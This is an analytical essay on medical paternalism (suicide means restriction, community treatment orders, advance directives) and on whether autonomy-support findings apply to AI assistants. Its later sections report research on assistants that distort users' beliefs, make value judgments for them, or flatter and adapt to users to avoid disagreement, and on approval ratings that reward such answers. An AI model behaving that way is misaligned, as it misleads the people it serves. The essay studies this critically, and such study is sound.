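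Brendan Saloner argued in 2026 that mandated treatment can expand a person's freedom if it is likely to help them, is proportionate to their offence and leaves them freer in the end. *Rethinking Mandated Drug Treatment*, written by addiction physicians, replies that his main evidence compares treatment with prison, which itself makes addiction worse. This criticism of the evidence is right, but Saloner's argument could still succeed wherever better evidence supported it. His argument would also justify overruling a capable person now to make them freer later, though they might not want later freedom on those terms.

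### Limiting access to means of suicide

Some protective measures save lives without anyone's consent. In the early 1960s, domestic gas was the most common means of suicide in England and Wales. Suppliers then gradually replaced it with non-poisonous gas. Clarke and Mayhew reported in 1988 that suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while rising in most of Europe. Some people turned to other methods, but far too few to cancel the benefit. Gunnell and colleagues found that Sri Lanka had 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous decade, after the government banned the most toxic pesticides.

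These are comparisons over time, not trials, and other things changed too. Still, the declines were large and came mainly from the method that had become less dangerous. A study that followed individuals supports the same conclusion. In 1978, Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The people police stopped may have been less determined than those who jumped, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who are stopped will find another way.

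Many suicidal crises pass, so a soft paternalist can support barriers and safer products to gain time. A barrier affects people who have thought about dying for years as well as people in a brief crisis, so it may sometimes obstruct a capable person's settled choice. But it interferes with almost nothing else that anyone wants to do, and the benefit is very large. Anyone who objects to it needs to claim something close to Feinberg's absolute right. The gas conversion does not count as paternalism, because suppliers changed the gas mainly to save money.

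A doctor can often get the same protection with the patient's consent instead of overruling him. For example, she might ask him on a better day to let his sister look after his medicines for a month.

### Community treatment orders

Compulsion in psychiatry has a weaker record. A community treatment order sets conditions for a patient living outside hospital, such as keeping appointments, and lets doctors recall the patient if he needs treatment. The Oxford Community Treatment Order Evaluation Trial (OCTET) tested these orders in England with 333 patients who had psychosis and were detained in hospital. Researchers randomly assigned them to leave hospital either under an order or on a short period of supervised leave followed by voluntary care.

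Burns and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in 2013. Within a year, 36% of each group had returned to hospital. The trial does not rule out a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a quarter fewer readmissions to a third more. The typical patient on an order spent 183 days under the initial compulsion, compared with eight days in the other group. In *Community treatment orders*, Burns and Molodynski (2014) suggest that mental health teams consider giving up the orders and work on their relationships with patients instead.

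Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, objects that the trial enrolled the wrong patients and that their psychiatrists probably did not use the orders assertively. The entry criteria give the first objection some support. According to *Cost and quality-of-life impacts of community treatment orders*, patients had to be able to give informed consent and then agree to take part, which would exclude many of the people whom psychiatrists most want to compel. (Being able to consent to a trial does not show that they could make a competent decision about their medication.)

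Other research has not clearly shown that compulsory treatment orders reduce hospital use. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* cites a 2018 review of 41 studies that found no consistent effect on readmissions or time in hospital. In a North Carolina trial described in *Community Treatment Orders in Australia in the Context of International Literature*, orders lasting more than 180 days were associated with fewer admissions, but only for patients who also received more intensive care. The trial did not randomly assign how long orders lasted. The extra care may explain the fewer admissions, and services could provide it without an order.

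### How coercion feels, and what support can still do

People's sense of coercion does not always match their legal status. In 1995, Lidz and colleagues interviewed 157 patients newly admitted to American psychiatric hospitals. Patients felt less coerced if they thought others had listened to them and treated them fairly and honestly. Threats and force were associated with feeling coerced, but persuasion was not. An angry patient might report both less fairness and more coercion, so mood may explain part of the link.

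Patients can come to believe that a decision was right and still feel coerced. Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed patients at admission and again several weeks after they had left hospital. Of those who had said at admission that they did not need to be there, 52% later said that they had needed it. But they still felt as coerced as before, and did not seem grateful. Owen and colleagues (2009) studied London patients who lacked capacity when they arrived. A month later, 83% of those who had regained it approved of the decisions others had made for them, compared with 41% of those who had not. This supports deciding for people who lack capacity, but it is little evidence on whether to overrule people who have it.

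Once someone has overruled a patient, part of the usual advice on autonomy support no longer applies. Deci and Ryan (2012), in *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, suggest that a doctor tell a smoker that the decision is wholly hers and that he will respect it either way. A doctor who is detaining a patient cannot honestly say that, but he can still give reasons, acknowledge how the patient feels and offer choices within limits:

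> "I'm not going to let you leave tonight, because I think you'd be in serious danger. You've told me you disagree, and you may still disagree next week. You can still decide who we ring, whether you eat first, and which of these two medicines you'd rather try. Another doctor will talk to you in the morning, and I'll show you how to appeal."

The small choices are real, and he does not pretend that they give the patient control. If he said "It's up to you" in front of a locked door, he would be deceiving the patient to make them feel autonomous.

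SDT researchers do not seem to have tested this approach with people who have just been overruled. The nearest good evidence comes from Safewards, a set of ten changes to psychiatric wards that included gentler ways of refusing requests and rules agreed between staff and patients. Bowers and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 31 English wards to these changes or to a staff health programme. The changes reduced conflict by 15% and staff use of measures such as restraint and forced medication by 26%. Better treatment of detained patients therefore seems to reduce further coercion, though it does not make the original decision less paternalistic.

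### Advance directives that bind a later self

A patient can also decide beforehand what others should do if she loses capacity. Most advance directives refuse treatment, such as a ventilator. A self-binding directive asks doctors to treat the person even if she objects at the time. It is often called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has twice spent her savings and lost her job during manic episodes. While well, she writes that if she stops sleeping and starts buying cars, her psychiatrist should admit her to hospital, whatever she says then.

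In a British survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder (Gergel and colleagues, 2021), 82% supported self-binding directives, mostly because their thinking changes when they are ill. Planning may also reduce coercion. In a French trial (Tinland and colleagues, 2022), 394 people with serious mental illness received either usual care or a peer worker's help in writing a directive. Over the next year, 27% of those offered help were compulsorily admitted to hospital, compared with 40% of the others. These directives were not self-binding, and the extra contact with a peer worker may explain part of the difference.

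If the woman lacks capacity when she resists, following her directive respects the only competent decision she has made. The case is harder if she is manic but still has capacity. Her psychiatrist would then be overruling a capable adult because of something she decided earlier, and people are normally free to change their minds. Waiting until she plainly lacks capacity could defeat the directive's purpose, because the savings may be gone by then. She might also have signed under pressure from her family, or failed to foresee what the admission would be like. Doctors can reduce these risks by naming specific warning signs in the directive, reviewing it every year and letting her cancel it whenever she is well.

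Dementia raises a deeper objection, because the earlier self never returns. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems very happy. He thinks that if she had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, doctors should follow it, because it expresses her considered view of how her life should go. Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Margo now enjoys her days and no longer holds the values behind the directive, and that few people who sign such directives know what dementia will be like for them.

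Dresser is more convincing about Margo's welfare, and Dworkin about the authority of her earlier decision. A directive can therefore revive the conflict between welfare and respect even after a person has lost capacity. If Margo develops pneumonia, antibiotics would probably give her more happy months, but withholding them would honour her last competent decision about her life.

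## Whether the findings carry over to AI assistants

Most of the research on autonomy support concerns doctors, teachers, parents and managers. People now also ask for advice about their health, careers and relationships from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models (programs that learn to write by training on large amounts of text). An assistant can easily say everything the supportive doctor said to the smoker. Whether this would help her as much depends on why those words work coming from a doctor.

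*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions by people who turn to assistants for emotional support. Users liked being able to talk anonymously at any time, without being judged or owing anything in return. Assistants also differ from doctors in who controls them and how many people they reach. Each of these differences could strengthen or weaken a link in the chain that SDT describes.

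| Difference from a doctor or teacher | Link it affects | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| No shared life with the user | Support to relatedness | Warm words may mean less, though she may find it easier to be honest. |
| No formal authority | Guidance to felt autonomy | It cannot withhold a prescription or a grade, so she can ignore it at little cost. |
| Constant availability | Support to competence, and motivation to persistence | She can get help with a craving at 3 a.m., but may not learn to manage alone. |
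| A commercial owner | Reasons to internalization | The advice may partly serve the company's interest in keeping her as a customer. |
| One style for very many people | Every link | A habit that harms one user in a thousand harms a great many people. |

An assistant's constant availability also makes internalization harder to detect. If the smoker consults one every evening, researchers would have to take the assistant away to find out whether she had made the goal her own.

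### Following advice without being better off

People seem willing to do what an assistant suggests. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers followed up after two weeks, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. But the advice did not improve people's wellbeing, so the fact that people follow advice does not show that it helps them. One conversation may be too little to affect wellbeing, and people may overstate how closely they followed the advice.

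A longer trial found a similar gap between how people felt and what they did. *Bloom* (2025) describes an exercise app with an AI coach that asks people for their own reasons and helps them adjust their plans. One participant said the app motivated her without making her feel guilty, and another felt in control. Researchers randomly assigned 54 people to use the app with or without the coach for four weeks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people with the coach used the app five times as much and changed how they thought about exercise, but were about as active as the others. With about 27 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.8 or larger, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as those in most trials of human advisers.

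Pooling trials gives a better estimate of the effect's size. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of research on adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots improved health behaviour by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, about 54 in 100 people with a chatbot would do better than the average person without one. The effect is a little smaller than the 0.15 to 0.25 that seems realistic for SDT programmes run by people, but the participants and comparison groups differed too much to compare the figures fairly.

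One recent trial seems to support the theory's emphasis on choice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers had people talk with ChatGPT every day for 28 days, randomly assigning them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics, or whatever they liked. According to the title, emotional support was better only when people chose it. However, people who bring their troubles to an assistant unprompted probably differ from those who don't, and the researchers did not randomize that choice. The support also reportedly shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. This is awkward for a theory that judges influence by whether people endorse it, because the influence may change what they endorse.

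Users do sometimes change or reject an AI's suggestions, though. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (Shah, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,352 messages exchanged by 38 university students and an AI wellbeing coach over a week. Thirty students accepted at least one suggestion unchanged, and thirty changed or rejected at least one. "I aim for 180 mins of intense workout a week, not 30," one replied. The study had no comparison group and excluded students with more severe symptoms of depression, who might have pushed back less.

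### Supportive and directive assistants

The most useful trial would randomly assign people to a supportive or a directive assistant, give both groups the same advice, and measure what they did and how their lives went. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Related experiments were already scarce in 2019, when *Identifying the Most Autonomy-Supportive Message Frame in Digital Health Communication* found only two digital health studies that had varied autonomy support.

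*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested chatbot styles close to those at issue here, but it measured only people's reactions. The study asked 158 Americans to imagine situations such as planning a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then responded to the plan. The direct version told people what they should not do and what they should do instead. The polite version used phrases such as "I respect your choice" and suggested an alternative. A third version included what looked like a slip of disapproval, followed by a correction.

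People felt that the direct chatbot threatened their freedom more than the polite one did (d = 0.77), which means about 78 in 100 people who got the direct version felt more threatened than the average person who got the polite one. They also found the polite version more persuasive, but rather dull. The difference in felt threat is much larger than the difference in defiance between the two social distancing messages (about 0.13), perhaps partly because the chatbot contradicted a plan the person had just stated. But nobody in the study had to give up a real dinner, and some of the polite messages gave a reason where the direct ones only gave instructions.

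Other results are mixed. *A Conversational Approach to Well-being Awareness Creation and Behavioural Intention* (2025) found no significant difference between the conversational styles of a digital wellbeing counsellor. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people tended to take more steps with an empathetic activity coach than with a plainer one, and trusted it more. But empathy is closer to support for relatedness than for autonomy. Cox and colleagues also cite a study of exercise robots in which people thought the polite robot was friendly but sometimes insincere, and worked harder for the rude one.

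Too much help may also weaken commitment. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that a more elaborate chatbot helped people write better goals but made them less committed to those goals. The researchers suggest that it may have reduced people's autonomy, though they offer other explanations. If the loss of autonomy is the reason, the smoker might do better with a vague plan of her own than with an excellent one written by an assistant.

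The quality of reasons seems to matter as well as their tone. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when the justification was bad. This suggests that people judge the reasons they get, which is encouraging for anyone who sees giving reasons as a form of respect.

### Testing models on simulated people

Researchers have also scored the assistants directly. In Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, four models advised seven simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Another language model, GPT-4.1, played all seven from written personality profiles, which produced 28 conversations. A further model, GPT-5.4, then scored each conversation from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire about support and frustration of the three needs.

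| Model giving advice | Autonomy support | Autonomy frustration | Net support for all three needs | Average words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29 | 1.05 | 4.16 | 276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 354 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90 | 1.10 | 3.52 | 313 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.76 | 2.10 | 1.73 | 587 |

(Net support is average support minus average frustration, so it can run from −6 to 6.)

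Mistral Medium did clearly worse than the others, partly because it offered solutions before finding out about the person's situation. All four wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the help-seeker did. Someone who has just had terrible news can't take in much at once, so replies of several hundred words are probably a mistake even when every sentence is considerate.

These scores don't directly measure wellbeing, because the caregivers were simulated and had no lives to improve. The questionnaire measures people's experience, but here one model guessed at the experience of a character played by another. Fonseca and colleagues warn that an apparent improvement in mood may only mean that the character echoed the adviser's language. They found no reliable difference between the models in how the characters' mood or stress changed, though with seven characters they could have missed a difference.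 They also relied on a single judge, made by the same company as one of the models, and companies have since released newer models. The study is better evidence about how these four models write than about how their advice affects people.

### Disempowerment and approval

Real conversations raise a different worry. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

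- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- her value judgments are not authentically her own
- her actions do not fit her values.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. An assistant might tell the smoker that her brand is harmless, which could distort her beliefs. It might rule on whether smoking makes her a bad mother, which could replace her own judgment. Or it might write a message ending her friendship with someone who nags her, and she might send it unchanged.

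Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would still be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. For example, some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

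Unlike the usual questionnaires on felt autonomy, this definition takes account of false beliefs. But potential for disempowerment does not necessarily involve harm or disrespect. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can reasonably defer to others, and that a doctor's control over medicines and information also creates this potential.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received more approval than average. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. It was well below average where there were signs that users had adopted judgments or taken actions that were not their own, probably because those signs often included regret. Users seem to have disapproved once they noticed that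 something had gone wrong, and it is hard for people to notice that their own beliefs are false.

Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. They might have liked the warmth of these conversations rather than the features that made them risky. So the finding does not show that people want assistants to mislead them, but it does make approval a poor measure of welfare. The smoker can rate an answer as soon as she reads it, long before she knows whether it helped her. If the answer was false and reassuring, she may approve of it because of the falsehood.

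Approval is also a poor measure of respect. A user may enjoy having an assistant flatter her into a choice, and resent one that honestly disagrees but leaves the choice to her. She can like an answer without having authorized the assistant to decide for her. The smoker who was glad her doctor had manipulated her had not consented to it, and a user who approves afterwards has not consented either.

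Ratings matter because companies have long used people's preferences to train assistants. They often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then reward the assistant for producing them. Sharma and colleagues tested one such preference model on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowerment. This suggests that such training doesn't necessarily make the problem worse, but doesn't solve it either.

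### Training for wellbeing instead

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every company should offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. The company would measure, for example, whether people later regretted a decision or made progress towards their goals, rather than their immediate approval. Users could choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

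Their proposal has its own version of the dispute over paternalism. They warn that heavy-handed guidance makes people resist, and that unlimited choice does not reliably make people better off. They try to resolve this by having users pick the assistant's role, having the assistant explain its objections briefly, and letting users overrule it. If the smoker picks the coach and it tells her she is making excuses, that is not paternalism, because she asked for it, and it could serve her better than agreement would.

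But choosing a coach does not authorize every method it might use. A company that rewards a model for reducing regret might get one that changes what people regret, or that manipulates them while leaving them feeling free. Anderson and colleagues are right that training should explicitly rule out manipulation, but someone has to be able to detect it. They also concede that defaults and labels can still steer people after they opt in. Accurate predictions could seem to justify overruling users, so users' right to overrule the coach has to be a fixed limit that is never weighed against predicted wellbeing.

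### Sounding supportive

To train or compare assistants, researchers have to turn autonomy support into a score. In *LifeSide*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) do this by having a language model rate conversations with simulated users from 0 to 5. An assistant that coerces or manipulates gets 0, and one that offers options but is mildly directive gets 3. To get 5, it must use non-controlling language, set out options and trade-offs, and respect uncertainty. These standards are sensible and require more than politeness.

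The judge has access to the simulated user's hidden thoughts but may miss options the assistant left out. An assistant that warmly compared the patch with a support group and never mentioned tablets could score 5. Under the guidelines, assistants also lose points for making major decisions on a user's behalf, so one that chose for a tired user at her request might score lower than one that kept handing the decision back.

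Training on such a score could also reward agreement. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment in which people felt less pressure on their freedom when an assistant adapted its position to theirs (2.09) than when it kept its own (2.75). Compliments made no significant difference. The easiest way to avoid making the smoker feel pressured may therefore be to stop disagreeing with her.

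She would then lose information she needs from an adviser. Suppose half of her plans are good. A frank adviser endorses 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so when he endorses a plan, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to about 82%. An assistant that endorses 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones raises that chance only to about 53%. She might feel better supported by the assistant, but she would learn almost nothing from its endorsement about whether a plan is good.

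The words "it's up to you" lose value in the same way. When a doctor says them and then accepts a refusal, the patient learns that the doctor meant them. If an assistant produces them because they score well, they are weak evidence of what it will do next. Researchers could learn more by checking whether an assistant mentions the option its owner profits from least, gives the same medical facts whatever the user hopes to hear, and drops a subject when the user asks. They could do this without deciding whether an assistant can be sincere.

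Researchers would also have to follow people for longer, because an assistant could offer the smoker a choice in every message and still leave her less able to make decisions without it. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of human autonomy and the sense of agency around robots. They found that most examined the immediate interaction or task, and hardly any examined the effects on people's behaviour or their lives as a whole.

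### Users in acute danger

Developers say their assistants become more directive when someone's life is at risk. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 line in the United States. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month, it said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, even if a business using Claude has restricted what it may discuss. For adults, these measures mostly withhold dangerous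 help and offer better help, so they do little to override people's own choices. Companies often revise such policies.

Sharma and colleagues make a similar exception for acute crises, when they think immediate safety should come before empowerment. Wu and colleagues make one too, allowing more direct guidance as long as it stays respectful and goes no further than safety requires. An assistant is badly placed to go further on its own, because it usually cannot examine the user, ask her family what has happened or properly assess her capacity to make decisions. It can tell her plainly that it is worried, give her a number to call, and encourage her to contact someone who can be with her.
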